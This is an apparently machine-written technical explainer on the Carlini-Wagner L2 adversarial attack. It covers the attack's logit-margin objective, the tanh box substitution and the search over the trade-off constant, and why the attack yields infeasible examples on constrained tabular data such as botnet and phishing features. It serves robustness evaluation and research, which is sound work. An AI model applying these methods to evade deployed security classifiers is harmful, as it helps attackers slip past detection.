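# The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and why it produces infeasible examples under feature constraints

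## Adversarial examples, distances and feasible feature vectors

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is an algorithm that makes small changes to an input so that a neural network misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) developed it on images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Each pixel in an image can change independently of the others. Researchers have since run the attack on tabular data, such as records of network traffic or web domains, where the numbers in a record depend on one another. For example, an average has to agree with the total it is calculated from, and a set of fractions has to add up to one. On such data, the attack tends to alter almost every number and return records that could not occur in the real world.

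### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a feature vector x, a list of n numbers describing one input, and assigns it to one of m classes. A neural network does this in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The last of these layers produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x), and a final function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

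softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the largest logit is the predicted label.

The gradient of an output lists its slope for each input number, which is how fast the output rises as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Training a network uses gradients with respect to its weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes gradients with respect to the input. If the logit for "benign" has a slope of 3 in some feature, raising that feature by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. This estimate assumes that the other features stay fixed, but in many kinds of tabular data, changing one feature requires changing others.

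An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network misclassifies, where x is a correctly classified input and δ is a small perturbation. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, such as "benign" for a malicious domain. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner consider only targeted attacks, but note that an attacker can get an untargeted result by attacking each wrong class in turn and keeping the example closest to x. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, that the two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two classes.

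The attack also assumes white-box access, which means the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights. Carlini and Wagner call this assumption conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the original. The attack needs gradients, so it does not run directly on models that have none, such as the decision tree ensembles common on tabular data.

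### Measuring the size of a change

"Close" needs a number, and attacks usually take it from the family of Lp norms:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For example, a record with four features might be changed by the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The L1 norm of δ (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. Its L2 norm (p = 2) is its Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. As p grows without limit, the formula tends to the largest absolute change, so the L-infinity norm is 0.4. The L0 norm is the number of features that changed, here 2, and is not derived from the formula.

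The L0 norm counts the changed features, regardless of how far each one moves. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, so it can stay small even if every feature changes. Carlini and Wagner observe that the L2 norm can stay small when many pixels each change a little. They built a separate attack for each of these norms. This report covers the L2 attack, which minimises the squared L2 norm of the change (0.25 in the example).

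For images, these norms approximate how noticeable a change is to a person, though Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none does so perfectly. The norms are even harder to justify for tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The change has an L0 norm of only 1, but it makes the applicant very different. Distances also depend on units, since a change of 1 in age is not equivalent to a change of 1 byte. Analysts therefore usually rescale features to a common range, such as 0 to 1, before measuring distances. This makes the distances comparable, but a small distance still need not mean that two examples are similar in practice.

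### From raw records to feature vectors

An image classifier's features are the raw pixel intensities, and any combination of intensities within the allowed range is an image, even if it shows only noise. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) contrasts this with fields such as threat detection, where engineers first compute features from raw records with operators such as totals, averages, minima and maxima, and the network receives only the results.

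Suppose a computer opens three network connections in a minute and sends 200, 300 and 700 bytes over them. The feature vector might hold a count of 3, a total of 1,200, a minimum of 200, a maximum of 700 and an average of 400. An attacker who controls the computer cannot set the average directly, but can change it by opening a fourth connection and sending, say, 800 bytes. The count becomes 4, the total 2,000, the maximum 800 and the average 500. This one action changes four features, by amounts that follow from the number of bytes sent. The average is a dependent feature because the total and the count determine its value.

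Real systems have many more features. Chernikova and Oprea grouped connections by 17 network ports over one-minute windows and obtained 756 features for a classifier that detects botnet traffic (traffic from computers under a criminal's remote control).

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses the term problem space for objects such as phishing pages or programs, and feature space for the vectors computed from them. An attack that works in feature space threatens a deployed system only if someone can build an object whose features match the vector. One example in the paper is a vector that no web page can match, because it has 100% of the page's links empty and 20% leading to other sites.

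### The rules a real record obeys

The feasible set consists of all feature vectors that some real record could produce. Chernikova and Oprea define a vector as feasible if there is raw data from which the permitted operators produce all its entries. Their example has four features that must sum to 1. The vector (0.2, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34) is feasible, but (0.5, 0.13, 0.33, 0.4) is not because it sums to 1.36, even though each entry on its own is a valid value between 0 and 1.

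Nobody can list the feasible set member by member, so researchers describe it with rules, called feature constraints. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write them all in one form, g(x) ≤ b, where g is a differentiable function that returns one number per rule and b holds the limits. If a lender caps debt at 40% of income, the rule is debt − 0.4 × income ≤ 0. An equation becomes a pair of inequalities, one in each direction. The common kinds look like this:

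| Kind of constraint | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a ≤ x ≤ b | Age lies between 0 and 120 |
| Immutable feature | new x = old x | A patient's blood group |
| Integer | x is a whole number | Number of network connections |
| One-hot category | every entry is 0 or 1, and the entries sum to 1 | Protocol: TCP is (1, 0, 0), UDP is (0, 1, 0), ICMP is (0, 0, 1) |
| Ratio | a·y ≤ x ≤ b·y | Bytes sent are at most 1,500 per packet |
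| Sum | x = y + z | Total debt = mortgage debt + credit card debt |
| Statistical relation | minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum | Bytes sent per connection |

Neural networks need numeric input, so one-hot encoding gives each category of a feature, such as "TCP", its own column, and a record has a 1 in exactly one of them. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat a record as invalid if any of these columns holds a value other than 0 or 1, if two columns of the same feature are active, or if none is. A valid switch from one category to another changes exactly two entries, each by 1.

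Ranges and integers concern one feature at a time. The rules that tie several features together are harder to respect, and some of them are not even linear. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, work with a loan dataset in which the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of months T:

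I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14, so a feature vector that combines those terms with any other instalment is infeasible. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten relations between features in a loan dataset, seven of them non-linear, and 94 limits on feature ranges. They found 360 relations in a set of botnet features.

Immutable features impose a different kind of constraint. A patient record with a changed blood group may describe a possible patient, but it cannot describe the same patient, or the attacker has no means of making the change. An adversarial example therefore counts as feasible only if its vector lies in the feasible set and its immutable features keep their original values.

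The list of rules used to describe the feasible set may be too short. Every real record satisfies every correct rule, but a vector can satisfy all the listed rules and still match no possible record. Suppose a vector describes two connections with a total of 800 bytes, an average of 400, a minimum of 200 and a maximum of 700. The average equals the total divided by the count and lies between the minimum and the maximum, but two connections of 200 and 700 bytes add up to 900. For this reason, Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a list of constraints on two properties: soundness, meaning that impossible records violate it, and completeness, meaning that genuine records satisfy it. An example that a study reports as satisfying the constraints may still be infeasible if the list is missing a rule.

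An attack that ignores all the feature constraints searches what Chernikova and Oprea call an enlarged feature space. This space has the same number of dimensions as before and is larger only because it includes many vectors that no record could produce, along with the feasible ones.

Of the 53 studies on tabular attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 take some account of feasibility. Only 13 handle all three of immutable features, the format and range of single features, and the relations between features.

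### A test for defensive distillation

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner wanted a strong test of a defence called defensive distillation, and were not concerned with whether feature vectors were feasible. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had proposed the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It retrains a network so that its outputs respond less to small changes in the input. They reported that it cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs.

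Defensive distillation divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before softmax during training. It trains one network this way, uses that network's output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape, and then runs the second network without the division. Carlini and Wagner explained why earlier attacks failed against the second network. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them roughly 100 times larger. Without the division, softmax then gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradients of the probabilities become so small that a computer often rounds them to zero. Attacks that relied on those gradients failed even though adversarial examples still existed. The new attack uses the logits instead, and it succeeded on every distilled network that Carlini and Wagner tried.

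Carlini and Wagner argued that a successful attack shows how small a change is enough to make a network misclassify an input, while a failed attack may only show that the attack was weak. They offered their attack as a minimum standard for anyone proposing a defence. For that purpose they needed to find the closest misclassified image, and the only constraint on an image is that its pixel values stay in the valid range.

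### Misclassified is not the same as feasible

Attack papers usually report an attack success rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the standard definition, which is the number of adversarial examples the model gets wrong divided by the number the attack generated. This rate counts misclassified examples even if they could not exist. That is mostly harmless for images, but constrained data requires a stricter count. Nishad and colleagues count an input as a success only if the same altered vector is both misclassified and within the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the term "feasible success rate".

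Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, a widely used attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient while staying within a fixed distance of the original, against a neural network that detects botnet traffic. The network misclassified 100% of the altered examples, but none of them satisfied the feature constraints, so the feasible success rate was zero.

The network was still vulnerable. A different attack from the same study, which treats the constraints as one of its goals, reached a feasible success rate of 100% on it. Silva and colleagues also found that unconstrained attacks made a tree-based classifier of network traffic look more robust than it was. They had to leave out the Carlini-Wagner attack because the model has no gradients, but two other attacks designed for images reached their target class every time. After Silva and colleagues discounted examples that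 were invalid or implausibly far from the original, the rate fell to 0.14%, which is a weighted score and not a count of feasible examples. In the worst case, the classifier scored 73 out of 100 for robustness against the unconstrained attacks and 13 against attacks that respected the constraints.

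## The objective function and its logit margin

Given an input x and a target class t, the attacker would ideally solve this problem:

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here D measures distance and C returns the predicted label. The last condition is the box constraint, which keeps each feature within its own fixed range. Carlini and Wagner took this formulation from earlier work on images, and it has no constraint that relates one feature to another.

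### From a label to a penalty

Gradient descent lowers a function by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which the function falls fastest. The label condition has no such direction, because the predicted label stays constant as the input changes and then jumps at the boundary between two classes. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. For example, suppose a network returns logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the attacker wants the second class. A change that moves the logits to 1.6, 1.4 and 0 closes four-fifths of the gap between the first two, but the network still predicts the first class.

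Carlini and Wagner replace the label with a function f that changes gradually and is at or below zero exactly when the network predicts t. They then move f out of the conditions and into the quantity that the search minimises:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

This is a penalty method. The search can now return a δ that misses the target class, but missing it adds a penalty to the objective. The trade-off constant c, which is positive, sets how much each unit of f adds. If c were 0, the best solution would be to leave x unchanged. Carlini and Wagner note that for some c, the best solution to the penalty problem is also the best solution to the original one.

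Szegedy and colleagues used the same device in 2013, in the first attack on deep image classifiers. They multiplied the distance by c instead of the loss, so in their version a large c favours small changes. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) say in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that the only real difference between the two formulations is the choice of f.

### The logit margin and the confidence κ

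For the L2 attack, D is the squared Euclidean distance, and the objective becomes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first argument of the outer maximum is the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1 if the target is the second class and 2 if it is the third. The margin is zero when the target's logit ties with the highest other logit, and the attack has succeeded when the margin is zero or lower. Only the highest of the other logits affects the margin, so if the target is the second class, raising the third logit from 0 to 0.9 leaves the margin at 1.

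The outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ. The confidence κ is zero by default, so f equals the margin until the network predicts the target class and stays at zero after that. As Xu and colleagues point out, the algorithm then works only on reducing the distance.

A positive κ lowers the minimum of f. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target logit is 5 above its nearest rival, which in a two-class network means a target probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.993. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) defines κ as the margin between logits that an example needs to count as a success. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also calls it a stopping criterion. This description fits f, which stops falling at that margin, but the distance term keeps pulling the example back towards x.

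Carlini and Wagner used κ to make examples that transfer, meaning that a second network misclassifies them too. They trained two networks, each on half of a set of handwritten digits, and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that transferred grew linearly until κ was about 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the second network was defensively distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. These values are specific to those networks, because κ is in logit units and the same margin is easier to reach in a network with larger logits.

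Code for the attack often looks slightly different from the formula. *l2 attack*, a version on GitHub, computes the larger of 0 and the margin plus κ. This equals f plus κ, a constant, so the minimum is in the same place. The same file has an untargeted option, which penalises the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the highest other logit.

### A linear example with four features

A small model makes the role of c concrete. Take a two-class detector, with "benign" as the target class, whose logit margin is linear in four features:

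margin = 2.85 − (3δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃ + 0.5δ₄)

The record starts with a margin of 2.85, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.945 that it is malicious. Raising the first feature by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.3. Suppose κ is zero and every feature starts far enough from its limits that the box constraint does not matter.

While the margin is positive, the objective is the sum of the squared changes plus c times the margin. Write w for the weights (3, 2, 1, 0.5). The slope of the objective in feature i is 2δᵢ − c·wᵢ, which is zero when δ = (c/2)·w. At that point, the margin is

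2.85 − (c/2)(3² + 2² + 1² + 0.5²) = 2.85 − 7.125c

This is positive whenever c is below 0.4, so the attack stops short:

| c | δ at the minimum | Length of δ | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.025) | 0.189 | 2.138 |
| 0.2 | (0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.377 | 1.425 |
| 0.3 | (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.075) | 0.566 | 0.713 |
| 0.4 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.755 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.755 | 0 |

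At c = 0.2, the objective for the unchanged record is 0.2 × 2.85 = 0.57. Moving the record to the boundary also gives 0.57, all of it from the distance term. Moving it halfway gives 0.1425 from distance and 0.285 from the penalty, for a total of 0.4275. A record that the network still detects therefore minimizes the objective.

When c is at least 0.4, the attack lands exactly on the boundary. Each step toward the boundary reduces the penalty by more than it increases the distance, but f is flat past the boundary, so going further only adds distance. Without the floor in f, the attack at c = 1 would overshoot and settle at δ = (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.25), 2.5 times as far from the original as the boundary point.

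For any linear margin, the threshold is twice the starting margin divided by the squared length of its gradient, which here is 2 × 2.85 / 14.25 = 0.4. A positive κ increases the margin the attack has to cover, so κ = 0.57 raises the threshold to 2 × (2.85 + 0.57) / 14.25 = 0.48 and makes the perturbation 20% longer.

In this model, making c larger than necessary does not change the minimum. Real networks are nonlinear, however, and a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent follow the steepest decrease in f, largely ignoring distance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but values above 1 produced examples further from the originals. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works.

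### Unsquared distances and single-logit networks

Some later papers, including Chernikova and Oprea's and *Undermining Image and Text Classification Algorithms Using Adversarial Attacks* (2024), leave the distance unsquared, as in the general formula that Carlini and Wagner give before specialising it to the L2 attack. This affects c because an unsquared distance adds the same penalty per unit from the first step. A squared distance has zero slope at the start, so even a small c moves the example a little.

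In the four-feature model, the unsquared version leaves the input unchanged until c reaches 1 divided by the length of the gradient, about 0.265. Above that value, it moves the input all the way to the boundary. Both versions end at the same point once c is large enough, but a value of c tuned for one can give a different result in the other.

Two-class networks often have a single logit. In Chernikova and Oprea's classifiers, a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the logit Z₁ for "malicious" into a probability that passes 0.5 at Z₁ = 0. Their penalty is c · max(0, Z₁(x + δ)). This is the same f with the benign logit fixed at zero, because softmax over (Z₁, 0) gives the same probability as the sigmoid. Chernikova and Oprea describe the benign logit as 1 − Z₁, which is inconsistent with their penalty because it would put the boundary at Z₁ = 0.5 instead of 0.

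### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven objective functions on 1,000 random instances. They report figures for handwritten digits and state that the functions ranked in the same order on small colour photographs. The table gives the mean L2 distance, with the success rate in brackets, for a target class chosen at random and for the hardest target class. The attack enforced the box constraint by a change of variables in every run.

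| Function | What it measures | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂ | Margin between probabilities, with a floor at zero | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ | Smoothed margin between probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ | How far the target probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
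| f₅ | Negative logarithm of the target probability | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f₆ | Logit margin, with a floor at zero | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇ | Smoothed logit margin | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The short distances for f₂, f₃ and f₄ are misleading because each mean covers only the successful attacks. Against the hardest target, f₂ has a mean distance of 2.93, but it failed on 82% of the inputs, and those where it succeeded were probably the easy ones. A different method of enforcing the box constraint raised f₂'s success rate on random targets to 74%, at a mean distance of 15.06. Under the same method, f₆ always succeeded, at a mean distance of 3.41. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which is true only among the functions that always succeeded.

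Errors in the printed formulas affect how to read this table. Carlini later turned them into a puzzle for language models, *find bug in paper*, where the task is to identify which of the seven formulas break the rule that f is at or below zero exactly when the network predicts t. The answer key lists f₁, f₃, f₄, f₅ and f₇.

Three of those are wrong. Minimising f₁ as printed would drive the example away from the target class. The formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of 2F(x′)ₜ − 2, where F(x′)ₜ is the target probability, but this quantity is never positive, so the logarithm is undefined. The rule fails for f₄ because a class can win with less than half the probability, such as 0.4 against 0.35 and 0.25. The key is too harsh on f₃ and f₇, however, because both apply the function log(1 + eᵘ) to a margin u and subtract log 2, which gives zero exactly when the margin is zero.

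The intended f₅ is presumably −log(2F(x′)ₜ), which is cross-entropy for the target class minus a constant. If f₁, with its sign corrected, were also cross-entropy for the target class, the two should have performed identically, but their results differed. An earlier version of the paper, which described untargeted attacks, defined f₁ using the probability of the original class, and that definition fits the results better.

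### Why one value of c does not suit a probability

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by how the slope of f changes during the search. A fixed c works only if the distance term and the misclassification term stay roughly in balance from start to finish. In a two-class network, the slopes follow directly from the softmax formula. The table shows how fast each function falls for each unit by which the logit margin falls:

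| Logit margin | Target probability (f₄) | Log of the original class's probability (early f₁) | Negative log of the target probability (f₅) | Logit margin (f₆) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Just above 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0 |

A confident network gives the target class almost no probability, and a small change in the input barely changes that probability. As the margin shrinks, the probability and its slope both rise exponentially. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, at the original images and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial examples.

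With an unsquared distance, the search leaves its starting point only if the slope of f is greater than 1/c. This requires a c of about a million at the start, whereas a value just above 2 would be enough near the boundary. This matches the average of 10⁶ that Carlini and Wagner found for f₄ when they let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Once the example has moved a little, the slope is hundreds of thousands of times larger but c has not changed, so the distance term barely affects the path.

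The problem remains when the distance is squared. With c = 1 and a slope of one in a million, the search stops after moving half a millionth of a unit.

Cross-entropy itself is not the problem. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that the gradient of cross-entropy for the target class is a sum over the other classes, each weighted by its probability. This gradient is at full strength when the original class has nearly all the probability, and it fades only after the target class has most of it. In a two-class network, the intended f₅ equals f₇, because −log(2F(x′)ₜ) = log(1 + eᵘ) − log 2, where u is the logit margin. This explains why f₅ came within about 3% of the logit margin on random targets.

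The logit margin has a steadier slope than either kind of probability loss. For the first 1,000 test images in each of their two datasets, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from the image to its adversarial example. The target logit changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. A linear function has a constant slope, so the same c works from the first step to the last.

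The early f₁ can keep falling beyond the decision boundary, because the logarithm of the original class's probability has no lower limit. An attack that uses it can therefore keep lowering its objective by moving further away, and Carlini and Wagner found that it produced strongly misclassified but distant examples. f₆ has a floor, and once it is reached, moving further no longer lowers f₆. *Logit Margin Matters* instead seeks strongly misclassified examples, because they have to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. It therefore treats it as a defect that cross-entropy fades after the attack succeeds, and looks for losses that keep widening the target class's lead. A large κ has a similar effect in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

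Researchers also use the logit margin outside the original attack. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which studies systems that combine the outputs of several parties' models, replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin in projected gradient descent because the margin gives stronger attacks.

### Distilled networks

f₅ and f₆ perform almost equally well on ordinary networks, but the choice between them is decisive on defensively distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an input's logits summed to an average of 5.8 on a standard network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. Gaps of that size between logits make the gradients of the probabilities round to zero. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a target class whose logit trails the largest by more than about 104 gets a probability of exactly zero.

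Carlini and Wagner changed only the loss in the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, replacing cross-entropy with the logit-based function, and the attack no longer failed on distilled networks. This confirmed that rounding had caused the failure. Dividing the logits by the temperature before softmax would also have fixed the attack.

With f₆, scaling the logits changes the right value of c but not the adversarial example, as the four-feature model shows. Multiplying the margin and all the weights by 100 gives a starting margin of 285 and weights of 300, 200, 100 and 50. The threshold for c falls from 0.4 to 2 × 285 / 142,500 = 0.004, while the perturbation at the boundary is still (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1).

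Real distilled networks differ from standard ones in more than scale. The L2 attack's mean distance for random targets was a quarter larger on distilled networks than on standard ones for digits, and about four-fifths larger for colour photographs. On digits, the distance had almost no correlation (−0.05) with distillation temperature between 1 and 100.

The objective f₆ must be computed from logits, so the instructions in *nn robust attacks*, Carlini and Wagner's own code, call for a model that returns its outputs without softmax. A user who leaves softmax in place minimises f₂ instead, and on handwritten digits, attacks using f₂ reached a random target only 44% of the time.

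## Staying in range and searching for the smallest change

The objective leaves two practical matters open: how to keep each feature within its range while gradient descent moves it, and what value to give c. Carlini and Wagner deal with the range through a substitution and find c by trial and error. In outline, the attack on an image x with target class t runs as follows:

```
best = none;  c = 0.001;  low = 0;  high = none

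repeat 20 times:
    w = arctanh(2x - 1)               # start at the original image
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2        # always between 0 and 1
        if the network assigns x' to t, and x' is closer to x than best:
            best = x'
        loss = squared L2 distance from x to x' + c * f(x')
        w = w after one Adam step that lowers loss
    if this run reached class t:  high = c
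    else:                         low = c
    if high = none:  c = 10 * c
    else:            c = (low + high) / 2

repeat the search from random points near x, still keeping best
round best to whole pixel values
if it no longer reaches t: change single pixels until it does
return best
```

The numbers of repetitions come from the paper. The starting value of c and the rule for updating it come from *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), a copy of the reference code. That file runs 9 search steps over c by default and does not include the random restarts or the rounding.

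### Three ways to respect the box

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either. Carlini and Wagner give each feature an unrestricted variable w and set x′ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2. For example, x′ is 0.5 when w is 0 and 0.9 when w is 1.1. Because x′ always stays between 0 and 1, gradient descent can move w freely.

They compared this substitution with two simpler methods. Projection takes an ordinary step and then moves any feature that has left its range back to the nearest limit. This interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the point from which they take the next step. Clipping lets features leave their range, but replaces any out-of-range value with the nearest limit before computing f. If a step moves a feature to 1.3, the network receives 1, as it would for 1.2 or 1.4. The slope of f in that feature is therefore zero, so the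 gradient gives no indication that a value of 0.8 would help.

With the logit margin as the loss, all three methods reached the target class on every handwritten digit. The mean distances were:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Clipping performs clearly worse than the substitution, but projection performs about as well, and is about 2% better on random and hardest targets. The substitution became part of the attack's definition even though the attack's results don't depend on it.

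The substitution keeps each fraction between 0 and 1 but does not constrain their total. Each feature has its own w, which sets that feature's value regardless of the others, so the search has as many dimensions as before. For example, setting w to (0, −0.95, −0.35, −0.20) gives (0.5, 0.13, 0.33, 0.4), Chernikova and Oprea's infeasible set of fractions.

### The search over c

The four-feature detector, with its threshold of 0.4, shows how the search closes in on the smallest c that works. With the reference code's settings, the nine runs would go like this:

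| Run | c | Reaches the target? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | No |
| 3 | 0.1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.325 | No |
| 7 | 0.4375 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.381 | No |
| 9 | 0.409 | Yes |

The first four runs find the right order of magnitude for c, and each later run halves the remaining interval. If there are ten or more runs, the code instead uses the last one to retry the smallest c known to work.

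On a real network, the smallest working c is a good choice but not always the best. Carlini and Wagner found that the distance it gave was within 5% of the smallest they could get from any c for 70% of inputs, and within 30% for 98%. The reference code reduces this problem by returning the closest successful example from any run and any iteration. Keeping the best iteration also matters because, with κ at zero, the minimum lies on the decision boundary and the optimiser tends to cross it repeatedly.

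### Adam and random restarts

Adam is a variant of gradient descent that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient, so each coordinate moves by roughly the learning rate (0.01 in the reference code) whether its slope is steep or shallow. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which produced examples of the same quality but much more slowly. With Adam, the loss came within 5% of its final value in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, but they ran all 10,000 "for completeness".

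Twenty runs of 10,000 iterations make 200,000 steps. Each step uses one forward pass through the network to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so a single start takes 400,000 passes.

Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point where every small move raises the loss although a better point exists further away. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner restart the search from points chosen uniformly at random inside a ball around the original image. Its radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a restart begins about as far from the original as the best example already found, in a random direction. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a random point lies on average at 99.9% of the radius, although Carlini and Wagner describe these points as close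 to the original.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

A stored pixel has one of 256 levels, but the search treats it as a continuous number. Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to the nearest level after the search ends. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, but can still push an example back across the decision boundary. If that happens, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the network predicts the target class again. They report that this repair never failed, and their success rates count only images that have been through it.

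Earlier attacks mostly skipped this step, which rarely mattered because their changes were large. An attack that changes every pixel by 10% moves each one by about 25 levels, so half a level more or less makes little difference. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes much smaller changes. On ImageNet, its perturbations for a random target have an average length of 0.96. A photograph at the size the attacked network takes has 268,203 colour values. If a perturbation of that length were spread evenly over them, each value would move by 0.47 of a level, and rounding would undo the entire attack.

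The repair works on images because pixel levels are close together and any pixel can change without making the others invalid. A count that runs from 0 to 20 has steps of 0.05 after rescaling, so rounding can move it by up to 0.025, more than twelve times as far as it can move a pixel. The columns that encode a category are even harder to round because they have to change together.

### Tabular features and the ends of the range

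Unlike a pixel value, the number of bytes a computer sends has no natural maximum, so someone has to choose one before the substitution can work. They usually choose the largest value in the training data. The attack can then never return a larger value, even if a real record could contain one.

Analysts often rescale features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 instead, which gives values such as −1.5 or 3. The attack computes its starting point with an arctanh, which is defined only for numbers between −1 and 1. Judging from the code, Carlini's version, which expects values between −0.5 and 0.5, would produce undefined numbers for such a record. Torchattacks, a widely used library that includes the attack, expects values between 0 and 1 and would move any value outside that range to the nearest limit, without warning, before starting the attack.

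A version for tabular data therefore needs a lower limit a and an upper limit b for each feature, with x′ = a + (b − a)(tanh(w) + 1)/2. The squared distance also depends on each feature's scale. It is 65,025 times as large on a feature that runs from 0 to 255 as on the same feature rescaled to 0–1, so the same c has a very different effect. The version in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark normalises the squared distance by the bounds, which the reference code does not do, according to the benchmark's documentation.

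Rescaling leaves a subtler difficulty. The slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is largest in the middle of the range and shrinks to nothing at either end. The table shows how many steps a feature needs to fall by 0.1, assuming that each Adam step moves w by the full learning rate of 0.01:

| Starting value of the feature | w | Slope | Steps to fall by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
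| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 125 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 0.002 | 236 |
| 1, in the reference code | 7.60 | 0.0000005 | 650 |

Much tabular data lies at the ends of the feature range, whereas few pixels in a colour photograph are completely dark or completely bright. Every binary feature and one-hot column starts at exactly 0 or 1, and a count whose minimum is zero starts at 0 in any record where nothing happened. The values of skewed features also cluster near the ends. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives income in loan data as an example of a skewed feature. If the highest income is 10 million, an income of 50,000 becomes 0.005 after rescaling, where the slope is about a fiftieth of its value in the middle of the range.

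When an input value is exactly 0 or 1, the arctanh used to compute w is infinite, so an implementation needs a workaround. The paper mentions widening the range slightly to avoid dividing by zero. The reference code shrinks the input instead, with much the same effect. It multiplies values between −0.5 and 0.5 by 1.999999 rather than 2, which puts the end points at a w of about ±7.6. The slope of tanh there is a million times smaller than in the middle.

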